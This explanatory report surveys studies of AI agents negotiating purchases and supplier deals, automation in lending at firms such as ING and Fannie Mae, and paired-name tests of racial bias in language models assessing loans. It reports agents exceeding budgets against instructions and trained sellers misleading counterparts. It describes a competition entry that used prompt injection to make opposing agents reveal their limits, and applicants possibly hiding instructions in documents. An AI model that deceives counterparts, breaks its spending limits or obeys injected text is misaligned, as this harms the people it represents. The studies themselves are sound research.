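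One agent also bought a man the same snowboard he already had, a mistake he would have caught if asked to approve the purchase. But asking the ruby's owner to approve a sale at $35 might not have helped, because the owner had no way to know about the $65. Anthropic says it doesn't recommend leaving people out of the process in this way.

The participants were volunteers from one company who were probably more comfortable with AI than most people. They traded cheap belongings with colleagues, using money from their employer, and nobody was trying to run a business. Anthropic designed the test, built both models and sells access to them, so it could gain from evidence that a better model is worth its price. The price comparisons cover only completed deals. If part of Opus's advantage came from finding better trading partners, the figures overstate its skill at bargaining.

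### Overspending with and without a cap

An earlier simulation with more expensive goods found a similar disadvantage for weak agents. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate over electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew an estimated wholesale cost, and only the buyer's agent knew the buyer's budget. Each model played both roles against every model.

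When DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, was the seller, weaker models paid about 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 itself did as the buyer. When it was the buyer, weaker models received 7% to 14% less than it did as the seller. These percentages refer to the sale price, so the sellers' profits fell by a larger percentage. The average payment was about $1.4 million, which suggests expensive properties dominate these figures.

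The seller's model generally affected the discount much more than the buyer's did. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. Project Deal found nearly equal effects for buyers and sellers, so this imbalance may depend on the models or the goods.

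Some agents also broke their instructions by exceeding their budgets. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, did so in 11.8% of cases, while most of the stronger models did so in less than 3%. No agent exceeded its budget when the budget was at least as high as the retail price. A payment company that enforces a signed limit could block these purchases even if the agent had agreed to them.

A spending cap doesn't stop an agent from overpaying within it. Several weaker models sometimes paid more than the retail price when given a budget 20% above it. In the conversations the researchers examined, this often happened after the seller asked about the budget early on and the buyer's agent revealed it. The seller then based its offers on that number. A shopper who sets a $700 cap for a $640 television may intend the extra $60 to cover delivery, but the agent may spend it on the television itself.

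Buyers' agents also won smaller discounts as their budgets grew, with a difference of nearly nine percentage points between the best and worst averages. Zhu, Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with generous budgets settle too early. That is plausible, but part of the difference follows from the experiment's design, because an agent whose budget is below the retail price can't complete an acceptable purchase without a discount, whereas one with a larger budget can. The models tested are also old now, and even in 2025 the stronger ones avoided most of the failures.

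### What a buyer's agent gives away

An agent can reveal roughly how much its buyer would pay without mentioning a budget. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) tested this with an agent shopping for wireless headphones. They gave the agent a description of the buyer, such as a graduate student who needed headphones for the library or an audiophile with an expensive home listening setup. They wrote six descriptions to represent people who would pay at most $50, $100, $150, $200, $300 and $500, but did not give the agent these numbers.

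The agent then talked to a seller's agent for up to four turns. Another agent read the conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay. For comparison, the researchers repeated the test after giving agents a dollar budget and telling them to keep it secret. Each version had 60 conversations per price level.

The table shows how much the estimate rose, on average, for each extra dollar in the buyer's limit. A figure of 1 means that the estimate rose by a dollar, and 0 means that it didn't change.

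| Version | Rise in estimate per extra dollar |
|---|---|
| Personal description | $1.00 |
| Description without financial words such as "budget" or "afford" | $0.85 |
| Personal description, with identifying details removed from the conversation afterwards | $0.93 |
| Secret dollar budget | $0.21 |

Alavi and Nozari call the cause "role coherence". An agent told to represent a student asks whether better headphones are worth another $40, while one told to represent an audiophile asks about sound formats and doesn't object to a $400 price. These questions help the agent find suitable headphones, but they also show the seller what kind of customer the agent represents.

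The estimates were less exact than the $1.00 figure suggests. Only 58% were within 25% of the intended limit, and the average estimate for the $50 student was $88. The buyers were fictional and their limits were the researchers' judgments, so the test shows that a model could recover those judgments, but not that it could infer a real customer's limit. Claude Haiku 4.5 played every role, and a different model playing the seller might be worse at interpreting the clues.

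Alavi and Nozari argue that instructions alone can't stop this kind of leak, but their test doesn't establish that, because they told only the agents with a dollar budget to keep it secret. To test the claim, they would have to give an agent a personal description and also tell it to hide signs of wealth. Removing details from a finished conversation is a different test, and it left some clues in place, such as a request for something "reasonably priced". One remedy they propose is a separate program that turns the description into a plain list of requirements before the agent contacts a seller. This would probably conceal more but make the choice less personal.

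The study also didn't measure whether buyers paid more. The seller's agent had fixed prices and was told to be honest, to offer up to 10% off if asked, and not to push expensive products. A real seller with the same information could raise the price or not mention the cheaper pair.

### Whether a seller can use what it learns

In theory, a seller who knows that the lamp's buyer would pay $60 should hold out for a price close to that. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested this on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The agents bargained over ten groceries and household goods, such as rice and soap. The buyer and seller named prices at the same time in each of up to six rounds. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The experiment varied whether both agents, only one or neither knew the other's limit.

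The agents reached a deal in at least 97.5% of trials in every condition, but the better-informed side got the worse share. In the lamp example, Opus 4.7's results imply an average price of about $46 when only the seller knew the other side's limit, and about $53 when only the buyer did. The uninformed agent held to a more ambitious price, and the informed one moved toward it. All five models showed the same pattern.

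The informed agents tried to mislead, but this didn't win them a better price. In one negotiation, a seller that could accept $1.29 asked for $1.95 and called that a "fair price". GPT-5.2 rated the informed agents' honesty between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale where 0 means an outright lie and 2 means withholding information without lying.

These results suggest that a seller running an ordinary model might gain little from the leak that Alavi and Nozari found. That may change if the seller trains its agent to make money. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, by rewarding it for its share of the surplus. When they trained only the seller, the price rose by 35% or 47% of the surplus, depending on the training method, which would be $7 or $9.40 for the lamp. With the more aggressive method, the average price exceeded the most the buyer should have paid, so the average buyer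 would have been better off without an agent. The trained sellers also became less honest, although the training didn't reward lying.

Each untrained model bargained only with a copy of itself, whereas Opus and Haiku bargained with each other. The goods cost only a few dollars, and the agents had no memory of earlier deals. But a large store has more reason and more data to train a negotiating agent than any of its customers do.

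### Instructions and model quality

Project Deal suggests that buyers can do little to improve their results except pay for a better model. Some employees asked their agents to be friendly, while others asked for hard bargaining and low opening bids. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item sold, but they had also asked for higher prices in their interviews, and the effect was no longer clear once Anthropic adjusted for this. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. Style instructions did affect how the agents wrote. When one employee asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, the agent haggled in character throughout.

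Two larger experiments found that instructions matter a great deal. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the instructions were the main difference between them. They held about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a tenancy and a job offer. (*Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) gives more than 180,000 for what appears to be the same competition.)

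Agents instructed to be warm reached more deals but did worse in them, while dominant agents did better when they reached a deal. An owner who needs to sell a lamp before moving house might therefore prefer a warm agent, while one who can wait might prefer a dominant agent. The agent in the best overall entry had instructions to prepare before it spoke: to set its goals, its acceptable prices and the point at which it would walk away, and to consider what the other side wanted. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and still claimed more than most other agents.

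The entry that claimed the most value for itself used prompt injection, putting text in a message that the recipient's model treats as an instruction. It got opposing agents to reveal their bargaining positions, then pressed them whenever they offered worse terms than those positions allowed. In the lamp example, the seller's agent would reveal its $40 minimum and the buyer would pay little more than that. Opposing agents rated this entry among the worst in the competition to deal with. That lowered its overall ranking, but a buyer who never expects to meet the seller again might not care about the seller's experience.

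In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for agents that bargained over a used Toyota. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could pay $22,000 elsewhere, leaving a surplus of $4,000. Participants earned bonuses based on how much of this surplus their agents won. Outcomes varied at least as much as when people bargained for themselves. Participants' characteristics, such as personality and gender, explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no information about them. The text of the instructions explained about 63%. Using a better model made little difference.

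This result is almost the opposite of Project Deal's, but the two tests measured different things. Anthropic compared aggressive instructions, taken from a short chat, with all others. Imas and colleagues asked people to write a full bargaining strategy, let them test it as often as they liked and paid them for good results. The competition's best entry also suggests that planning helps more than a tough manner. A buyer may therefore gain nothing by telling an agent only to "negotiate hard", and could do better by working out when to walk away. Few people are likely to put in that effort for a $60 lamp, and those who write poor instructions may never find out how much money they lose as a result.

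### Bargaining with suppliers

Companies began letting software negotiate for them before shoppers did. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, Walmart began using a platform from the company Pactum in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts too numerous for its staff to handle one by one. They don't report how much Walmart saved or how its suppliers fared. If nobody would otherwise have renegotiated those contracts, even a mediocre agent could have saved money, so savings alone would not show how close the agent came to the best available terms.

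In simulations, researchers set the supplier's limit, so they can measure how close an agent gets to it. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models each ran a simulated business for a year and bargained with suppliers over prices. A model scores 1 if it gets the price down to the supplier's cost and 0.50 if it accepts the supplier's first quote. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 0.811, and Kimi K2.6 scored lowest, at 0.596.

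If the score rises evenly as the price falls, these results mean that Opus 4.7 would pay about $48, and Kimi K2.6 about $56, for a lamp that costs its supplier $40 and is first quoted at $60. Both negotiations would look successful, since the supplier agreed to a price below its opening quote.

The share of negotiations that end in a deal wouldn't tell a purchasing manager much about how good an agent is either. Of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers, all but 73 (over 99%) ended in a deal, and the model itself had refused in 72 of those 73. Sixteen of the 18 models also tended to pay more when they bought the same item from the same supplier again, which a firm with records of past purchases could notice.

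*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), another simulation of supply contracts with private information, found that more capable models captured more of the available surplus. They were also better at avoiding contracts that left one side worse off than no deal. This result and *E-Commerce Bench* suggest that the gap between models persisted in the 2026 generation, though neither study used real suppliers.

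### The better deal that nobody sees

The principal can see the price the agent paid and can often read the whole conversation, but neither shows what price the other side would have accepted. Approval before payment is therefore a weaker check here than in ordinary shopping. It can stop an agent from buying a second snowboard or exceeding a budget, but a person who approves the lamp at $57 can compare that price only with the $60 limit.

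People who hire a human broker have the same problem. A homeowner who sells for $400,000 usually doesn't learn that the buyer would have paid $420,000, and a broker who wants a quick commission has little reason to find out. People who bargain for themselves miss good deals too. In a trading game with coloured chips, groups of three people achieved only 53.7% of the maximum total gain, mostly because they made cautious trades and favoured even swaps. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, used that result as a baseline when they gave 243 people AI help with the same game.

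Groups whose members could hand a turn over to an agent gained about eight percentage points more than the baseline, although the difference could be due to chance after correcting for the three kinds of help tested. About half of the advantage over the other kinds of help went to people who weren't using the agent, because they received better offers from those who were. Participants preferred an adviser whose suggestions they could accept or change, and many seem to have valued making the final decision even though it didn't bring them the largest gains.

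The comparison with brokers is therefore good evidence that people could also miss a better deal without knowing it before they used software agents. It is weaker as a defence of agents, because none of these experiments included a professional broker. A homeowner can also ask several brokers what the house should fetch, and their mistakes will differ. If thousands of sellers use the same model and it always sets the opening price too low, they will all lose money in the same way and won't discover the problem by comparing results.

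Software has an advantage over a broker because someone can rerun the same negotiation with a different agent. Anthropic had to run several copies of the market to discover that the ruby could sell for $65. The owner of a single ruby can't do that because a real buyer won't agree to start over. The company that supplies the agents could run such tests and publish the results, but customers on its cheaper model would then learn how much money that model loses them.

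## Lending in practice: which steps software takes and how its loans perform

Lending decisions are easier to judge than bargaining, because a lender eventually learns whether the borrower repays, while a buyer may never learn that a better price was possible. Most of the evidence concerns scoring models, which use past loans to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay. Language-model agents are newer to lending and so far handle mostly paperwork, though at least one lender expects them to approve loans without a person.

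### From documents to reasons

A loan application involves seven pieces of work. The table lists software that now does each one, with examples from the lenders discussed below.

| Work | Decision step | Software | What is left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting documents | Gathering information | Language-model agents at ING | Asking for whatever is missing |
| Checking identity and income | Gathering information | Programs that match the application to bank and employment records | Sorting out mismatches |
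| Scoring the risk | Shortlisting or sorting | Scoring models | Little, unless the model refers the file |
| Applying policy rules | Shortlisting or sorting | Fixed rules, such as a limit on debt relative to income | Making exceptions |
| Setting the price | Choosing | Rules based partly on a credit score | The borrower compares offers |
| Approving or refusing | Choosing and committing | Scoring models and rules for simple cases; agents that advise on hard ones | Deciding the hard cases |
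| Giving reasons | Review or appeal | Agents that help explain possible outcomes at ING | Hearing an objection |

Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter does several of these jobs for American mortgages. If a teacher also works weekends in a shop, the software looks for each wage among her bank deposits and considers how recent and regular the payments are and how long they have continued. Since an update in June 2026, described in Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2026), it tries to confirm her income from each employer separately instead of combining the two. If her application names the school but her employment record names the county, the software tries to match the names. If it can't, it reports the employer it found, and the lender has to find out why the names differ.

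A payslip from a firm that closed last year would probably fail these checks, because no recent wages would match it. The software also alerts the lender when someone claims to be a first-time buyer but has a mortgage on their credit report. It catches some of the errors that an attentive loan officer would, and it checks every file, but a person still has to ask the applicant for an explanation.

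A scoring model can also find patterns that an underwriter might miss. Schwartz and Threadgill (2024), in *Enhancing the Credit Risk Assessment to Provide Greater Certainty in Lending*, report that borrowers with student loans tended to repay better than similar borrowers with the same debt-to-income ratio but no student loans. A human underwriter could easily have treated the student loan as just another burden. But a model can use a pattern only if the file contains the relevant data. Desktop Underwriter can count good cash management in an applicant's favor, yet only about 7% of recent applications in 2024 included enough bank data for that assessment.

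According to Fannie Mae's *There's More to Mortgages than Credit Scores* (2026), its Desktop Underwriter software does not use credit scores to assess risk, but the scores help determine what a loan costs. Two borrowers could therefore get the same result from the software and be offered different interest rates.

### One change, many lenders

Fannie Mae can change the standard overnight for every lender that uses its software, whereas human underwriters become stricter one at a time. In November 2025, it stopped requiring a minimum credit score and relied on its own risk model instead. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates* predicted a negligible effect on approvals. In June 2026, Fannie Mae changed the model's minimum standard and expected a "moderate reduction" in the number of applications that receive the best rating, Approve/Eligible. The new standard applied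 only to files created on or after 27 June, so two identical households could get different results if one lender created its file on 26 June and the other on 27 June.

That rating is about whether Fannie Mae would buy the loan, and the lender can still decide whether to make it. But a lender that depends on selling its mortgages has little reason to approve one that Fannie Mae won't buy.

WTOP reports a machine-learning update by Fannie Mae in January 2026, but the company's fact sheet from that month doesn't mention machine learning. It describes a proprietary risk model, built on the company's own loans, that has been in use since 2000. Fannie Mae may therefore have only used one statistical method to improve another. Neither account suggests that a language-model agent now judges applications.

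Schwartz and Threadgill, writing for Fannie Mae, report that the previous major version, released after a 2024 redesign, improved on its predecessor by 14% on the main measure of how well the software ranked risky loans, and about 4.5 times on the main measure of how closely predicted problems matched actual ones. These figures don't compare the software with human underwriters. The redesign allowed as many as four updates a year, up from one or two. More frequent updates can correct errors sooner, but a borrower refused in March may have trouble learning which change got a similar applicant approved in June.

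### What the remaining staff decide

A lender can claim to keep people involved while giving them very different jobs.

| Lender | What software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| ING, the Netherlands | An agent reads documents and suggests how to proceed | Assesses every application and makes the final decision |
| Deutsche Bank, Germany | AI speeds up decisions on company loans | The published accounts don't specify who approves |
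| Liberis, business finance | Automates 85% of decisions; an agent prepares complex cases | Decides the complex cases |
| Upstart, United States | Fully automates more than 90% of loans | Upstart's staff intervene in the rest |
| Klivvr, Egypt | Agents are expected to underwrite | No approval planned for those decisions |

ING uses its agent for mortgage applications that fall outside the bank's standard criteria. NL Times reports that about 80% of its mortgage applications do, for example because the applicant is self-employed or will retire within ten years. Staff used to search through these applicants' documents by hand. The agent now analyses them, helps explain possible outcomes and suggests ways to move the case forward, while an employee remains responsible for the assessment, according to ING. The pilot began in March 2026, and DutchNews' *ING is first Dutch bank to use AI to check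 mortgage applications* (2026) reported in June that about 50 mortgage specialists were using the tool.

When a self-employed baker applies for a loan, the employee handling her file may see a summary and a suggested next step from the agent. If the summary leaves out a year in which the bakery lost money, the employee will notice only by checking the accounts, which is the work the agent was meant to save.

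ING reports fewer errors and faster decisions, and expects staff to have more time for complex applications and for talking to brokers. Applications already took only three days on average, so much of the benefit may come from saving labour, and the bank cites a looming shortage of qualified assessors. Computer Weekly's *ING increases use of AI in mortgage application process* reports that the bank's chief operating officer, Marnix van Stiphout, expects AI to let some operations run with 25% fewer people, though he said the bank could use the spare capacity for growth and harder tasks. If 25% fewer employees handled the same number of mortgages, each would have a third more files to decide, and human review would weaken unless the agent saved at least as much time as the extra files required.

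Van Stiphout also said that mortgage customers would no longer need to speak to a person while the bank gathered their data and checked their credit. An employee would still make the final decision, but the bank would lose one chance to ask the baker about her bad year. ING is introducing the change gradually, with separate agents for retrieving salaries and handling documents in the Netherlands and Germany. Van Stiphout told FF News that the agents "operate within fenced fields". A salary agent can still misread a salary, but it can't approve a loan based on that mistake.

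Deutsche Bank has disclosed less about the person's role. Reuters' *AI cuts some Deutsche Bank corporate loan decisions to minutes* reports that a project that went live in summer 2026 has cut some decisions from weeks to minutes for smaller companies and from months to weeks for multinationals. Reuters' German account of the same interview, *Deutsche Bank macht sich fit für die "KI-Ökonomie"* (Sims and Ersen, 2026), presents the shorter times as goals for a project already under way. The bank may have achieved them in some cases but not yet across its lending.

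Neither account specifies whether a banker approves the small loans. An employee could approve a prepared file in a few minutes, so the speed alone doesn't show that software decides. But that is too little time to read a company's financial statements, question its owner and reconsider the terms, so if a banker does approve the loans, they must rely largely on what the software has prepared. Deutsche Bank has an internal platform for monitoring and controlling its agents. Such a platform can help the bank find a faulty agent, but it doesn't give an individual company a person who will hear its case.

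Liberis, which finances businesses, had already automated 85% of decisions, the easier ones, when it introduced an agent for the harder cases in 2025. The agent collects information from bank accounts, company records and credit bureaus, then gives a human underwriter a risk summary, a suggested action and a confidence score. The Paypers' *Liberis rolls out Ada, an AI underwriting agent* (2025) reports that the underwriter makes the final decision and that the company uses the underwriter's responses to improve the system.

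Those responses could improve the agent's judgement or reinforce its mistakes. If underwriters accept a poor suggestion because they are busy, the system may record their agreement as evidence that the suggestion was good. Liberis could reduce this risk by having some underwriters decide before they see the agent's advice, and by learning from repayment as well as approval.

In the American consumer-loan market, Upstart connects borrowers with more than 100 banks and credit unions. Upstart (2026) reports that more than 90% of its loans are fully automated, "with no human intervention by Upstart", which doesn't rule out intervention by a partner bank's staff. The figure is also a share of loans, not of applications. Suppose 1,000 people apply and software approves 450 of them at once. Another 200 have to send documents to an employee, and 50 of those get a loan. The company could then report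 that 90% of its 500 loans were automated, although a person had handled 200 of the 1,000 applications.

Klivvr, an Egyptian company, plans to go further and let language-model agents, or similar agents, underwrite loans. It expects to do this "without any human approval" soon, according to EnterpriseAM, so the plan isn't yet evidence of how such loans perform. Klivvr has more than 700,000 users and offers financing that ranges from instalment plans of up to 500,000 Egyptian pounds to single purchases of up to 15 million, according to Zawya's *Klivvr showcases its vision for the future of fintech and AI*. The published plan doesn't specify which of these the agents would handle, though removing human approval would be a much bigger step for the largest purchases, whose limit is 30 times that of the instalment plans.

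Egypt's rules may also limit which models lenders can use. Central bank rules effectively prevent banks from sending customer data to services such as ChatGPT, and non-bank lenders told EnterpriseAM that they feel similarly constrained. Lenders that experiment with AI often run smaller, open models on their own computers. If Klivvr does the same, its agents may be less capable than the models in published tests, but borrowers' data would stay on its own computers.

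Todd Wilcox, who runs HSBC in Egypt, objects to leaving final decisions on company loans to software because he would have to defend them to depositors if the bank failed. A rejected borrower needs a different kind of accountability, from someone who can reopen the application, and a bank may not offer that even if an executive takes responsibility for its losses.

### Agents on the borrower's side

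A borrower's agent can compare advertised mortgages without access to their bank account. To estimate what the borrower would be offered, or to fill in an application, it may also need their payslips, bank transactions and details of their debts. Banks have begun to restrict such access. In October 2026, JPMorgan's chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, said that some agents transferred money using shared logins and screen scraping, which means reading data from pages designed for people. He called these methods "not secure" and said the bank blocked them where it could. Barnum also warned that customers who share their login details could be responsible for what an agent does, as Engadget reports.

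His remarks were about account access and transfers, not loan applications, but an agent that can't log in also can't collect a year of transactions for a lender. The borrower can download the records and pass them on. This is safer because it doesn't let the agent move money, but it leaves the borrower to do one of the most tedious parts of the application. A better arrangement would let the agent read selected records without giving it the password or letting it make payments.

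Lenders can get the same information more easily. For Desktop Underwriter's cash-flow assessment, the lender obtains twelve months of bank data through an authorised company. If banks allow these reports but block borrowers' agents, the lender's software can examine an applicant's finances in detail, while the applicant's own software has to estimate them. The borrower could then miss a cheaper offer, as with blocked shopping agents.

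Deutsche Bank is preparing for its agents to deal directly with customers' agents. Reuters reports that the bank wants clear accountability and controls for these exchanges. A company's agent could answer the lender's agent at once, without a banker passing on each message. It could also reveal that the company would accept a higher interest rate, much as a shopping agent can reveal what its buyer would pay.

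Lenders also offer their own agents. Klivvr's assistant, K.ai, can look for offers on products and calculate the instalments, according to Zawya's *Klivvr launches K.ai, Egypt's first interactive AI assistant in fintech applications*. Shahidi and colleagues would call this lender-supplied assistant a bowling-shoe agent. Klivvr earns money when people borrow, so it has little commercial reason to have K.ai suggest saving up for a purchase instead.

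### Software compared with loan officers

A lender's records alone can't show whether software chooses better than people. If software handles the easy applications and officers handle the rest, its loans will default less often even if it chooses no better. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning applications to software or officers at random.

In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) compared algorithmic and human underwriting of American car loans, using about 140,000 applications that a lender had randomly assigned to one or the other. The algorithm's loans earned about 10% more profit each and had a default rate about 7% lower. These differences are relative, so for every 100 defaults among loans underwritten by people, there would be about 93 among the same number underwritten by the algorithm. The algorithm's advantage was larger for complicated loans and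 where underwriters' incentives were more likely to conflict with the lender's.

That result casts doubt on the practice of automating easy loan applications and leaving hard ones to people. A car loan can be complicated because it involves weighing many numbers at once, which software does well. The baker's mortgage may be hard because, for example, an explanation appears only in a letter. Lenders should therefore distinguish applications that need more calculation from those that need more information. The study also measured the lender's gains, and a more profitable loan isn't necessarily better for the borrower.

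Officers can add information that application forms don't contain. A supplier's credit officer might know, for example, that a customer has just lost its largest contract, weeks before the loss affects any payment record. In *Machine + Man* (2020), Costello, Down and Mehta ran a randomised experiment with companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. All the companies had a machine-generated credit model, but some also received a slider that let them adjust its assessment. Access to the slider improved lending outcomes on average.

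The two experiments are compatible. Jansen and colleagues compared an algorithm with people who decided in its place, while Costello and colleagues compared a model alone with a model that people could adjust. Together they suggest that a lender may do best to start with a statistical estimate and let someone change it for a good reason. They don't show that having an employee approve an algorithm's answer always helps, because an employee with no extra information has no basis for correcting it.

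Discretion can also let prejudice affect lending decisions. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) studied the Paycheck Protection Program, through which American lenders issued government-backed loans to small firms during the pandemic. Black-owned firms got these loans disproportionately from highly automated online lenders, especially in places with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their processing, their lending to Black-owned firms rose. Differences in how firms applied, in their existing bank relationships and in their performance did not fully explain these results.

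Automation helped partly by removing biased decisions, but also by making small loans worthwhile and letting banks serve firms farther away. The lenders bore no credit risk under the program, so the study provides little evidence on whether software can predict who will repay. It is still relevant to today's document agents, which also reduce the cost of processing a file. A bank might use the savings to accept smaller borrowers it previously considered too much trouble.

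A loan officer's power to override the model can help a borrower whose circumstances the model missed or harm one the officer dislikes. To help tell these cases apart, a lender can record each override and the reason for it, then compare how often officers help or penalise different groups and how the resulting loans perform. The lender would also need to lend to some applicants whom officers refused against the model's advice, because otherwise there would be no repayment records for that group.

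### What newer lenders' results add

All three studies concern earlier systems. Recent company results cover newer loans, but they lack comparable control groups. Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026) includes a useful warning about automated lending. The company forecasts that its main personal loans from five of the seven quarters between April 2023 and December 2024 will return less than the targets it set when it made them. (The filing exists because the original version wrongly named the last quarter of 2025 instead of 2024.)

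Returns fell short of target for four quarters in a row, which suggests that a model can repeat an error across many loans before lenders can see it in repayments. Loan officers can also share a mistaken view of the economy, though they are less likely to apply exactly the same view to every borrower. The misses don't show that officers would have done better, since they would have faced the same economy. They also don't show that the loans lost money, since a group of loans expected to return 10% would miss its target by returning 8%.

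Upstart also had to pay $22.6 million in the second quarter of 2026 under agreements to buy back loans or compensate their owners, compared with an immaterial amount a year earlier. The payments equaled about 0.13% of the $17 billion outstanding on the loans covered. Identity theft, which automated checks are supposed to catch, can trigger such payments, but so can breaches of lending law or of promises made to investors. The total therefore doesn't measure how often identity checks failed.

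Software vendors report much better results. Synapse Analytics, whose software more than 50 institutions use, told EnterpriseAM that its clients approve up to five times more customers with 40% fewer bad loans. This could mean that the share of bad loans fell by 40% or that the number did. If a lender went from approving 1,000 loans, of which 100 went bad, to approving 5,000, it would have 300 bad loans under the first reading and 60 under the second. Synapse's co-founder also described banks going from 10,000 approvals a month to 10,000 a day, which is about 30 times as many and well above the company's own figure of up to five times.

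Zest AI, an American vendor, claimed in 2024 that it had helped lenders approve 49% more Latino applicants and 41% more Black applicants without increasing risk, WTOP reports. These figures don't show that disparities shrank. If approvals of white applicants rose by 50%, for example, Latino and Black applicants would have fallen slightly further behind in relative terms. A useful comparison would give every group's approval rates before and after lenders adopted the software, along with interest rates and defaults.

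The fastest lenders also leave their methods unclear. Better, an American mortgage company, reports a median decision time of two minutes and 24 seconds. WTOP says Better uses ChatGPT to create a "conversational credit decision engine". That speed is possible whether the language model only holds the conversation while conventional rules and a scoring model decide, or has more influence over the decision.

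### Why scoring results don't carry over to agents

A scoring model learns from loans that people did or didn't repay, so developers can compare its predictions with later defaults. If it assigns a 5% risk to 1,000 borrowers, about 50 should default. A general language model, which learns mainly from text, may write a sensible account of the baker's finances without being able to tell a 5% risk from a 10% one. The good results in the car-loan experiment came from the algorithm the lender used, so an agent would have to be tested separately.

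Agents are also more sensitive than scoring models to things borrowers can control. An agent that reads explanatory letters could help the baker if a flood closed her shop for three months, but it could also favor applicants who write persuasively or pay someone to write for them. A dishonest applicant might hide instructions to the agent in a document. Researchers have found similar weaknesses in shopping and bargaining agents. Some language models also show racial bias in lending tests, which is another reason not to assume that an agent will match a scoring model's record.

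The problem remains when the two kinds of software are combined, because an agent can give a good scoring model wrong information. Suppose someone earns $4,000 a month plus an annual bonus of $6,000, and pays $2,000 a month toward debts. Averaged over the year, the bonus adds $500 a month, so debts take up 44% of income. If the agent reads the bonus as monthly, income becomes $10,000 and the figure falls to 20%. Even an accurate scoring model would then base its score on the wrong income. An employee could catch the error in seconds by looking at the payslip, but might have no reason to doubt the score if they saw nothing else.

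A lender could test an agent by randomly assigning similar applications to the agent or to staff and using the same scoring model for both. Checking the extracted facts against the original documents would reveal some errors within days, but repayment takes far longer to observe. In mid-2026, Upstart was still forecasting the final returns on some of its 2023 loans. A lender that replaces its agent's language model every few months would therefore switch models before it knew how the earlier agent's loans had performed.

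## Paired-application tests of language models as credit assessors

A lender can find out in a day whether a language model treats two names differently, but it may wait years to learn which borrowers repay. In tests on models from 2024, some models refused Black applicants more often than otherwise identical white applicants or quoted them higher interest rates. The gaps were usually largest when the application stated the applicant's race. Later tests that changed only the name found little or no gap. None of these tests was run on a complete system that a lender uses.

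### One application, two names

In this invented example of a paired-application test, only the name differs:

| | First application | Second application |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Emily Carter | Lakisha Carter |
| Income | $82,000 | $82,000 |
| Credit score | 660 | 660 |
| Loan | $280,000 | $280,000 |
| Property value | $350,000 | $350,000 |
| Model's answer | Approve at 6.5% | Approve at 7% |

The method comes from field experiments on hiring. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that employers responded at different rates to fictitious résumés with names that suggested different races.

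If the model always gives the same answer to the same text, the name caused the half-point difference. If its answers vary, the auditor needs repeated runs or many pairs to rule out chance. The auditor also needs several names for each group, because a name usually signals more than one thing, as *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out. "Lakisha" may suggest an age or a social class as well as a race. In a medical audit, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), one apparent pattern came from a single name.

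A gap doesn't show which rate is right, since 6.5% may be too low or 7% too high. A lender's decisions can also be unfair overall even when the test finds no gap. For example, a model that ignores names can still refuse more Black applicants if it gives too much weight to a credit score that understates their ability to repay. The test can't detect this because both applications have the same score.

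### Gaps in the 2024 models

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test on mortgages. The researchers took 1,000 real American applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, combining two races with three credit scores. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then decided whether to approve each loan and chose an interest rate.

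*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025), the team's updated paper, reports that Black applicants had an approval rate 8.5 percentage points lower than otherwise identical white applicants, and interest rates 35 basis points (0.35 percentage points) higher. Both gaps were larger for applicants with low credit scores. At a score of 654, the interest rate gap was about 47 basis points, which would add roughly $35,700 in interest to a $334,000 loan over 30 years. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta showed similar patterns.

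These applications stated the applicant's race, which a lender would normally keep out of the decision. Slides by Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) also give results for applications that only hinted at it:

| How the application signalled race | Approval rate for Black applicants | Interest rate for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Stated it | 8.5 points lower | 35 basis points higher |
| Name | 1.3 points lower | 10 basis points higher |
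| City with a large or small Black population | 0.3 points lower, possibly by chance | 6 basis points higher |

The name result is closer to what a lender might see. It would mean about 130 extra refusals per 10,000 Black applicants. By comparison, *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* reports unexplained denial gaps of one to two percentage points in real mortgage lending, and attributes at least part of them to risks the researchers couldn't observe directly.

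Bowen and colleagues then added the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. This eliminated the approval gap and reduced the interest-rate gap from 35 to 14 basis points. They tested the sentence on applications that stated race, so it may not work as well when the applicant's name is the only indication of race.

*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2025) tested five models that anyone can download, all available by July 2024. The models assessed whether a loan should be approved and set an interest rate. For the main test, the researchers created 197 mortgage applications that resembled real ones from 2019. They either stated the applicant's race or named a university, which was Howard, a historically Black university, or Brigham Young, where few students are Black. The table shows how many basis points higher the models' rates were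 for the Black applicant or the Howard graduate.

| Model | Credit score only, race stated | Full application, race stated | Full application, university named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 5 | 4 |
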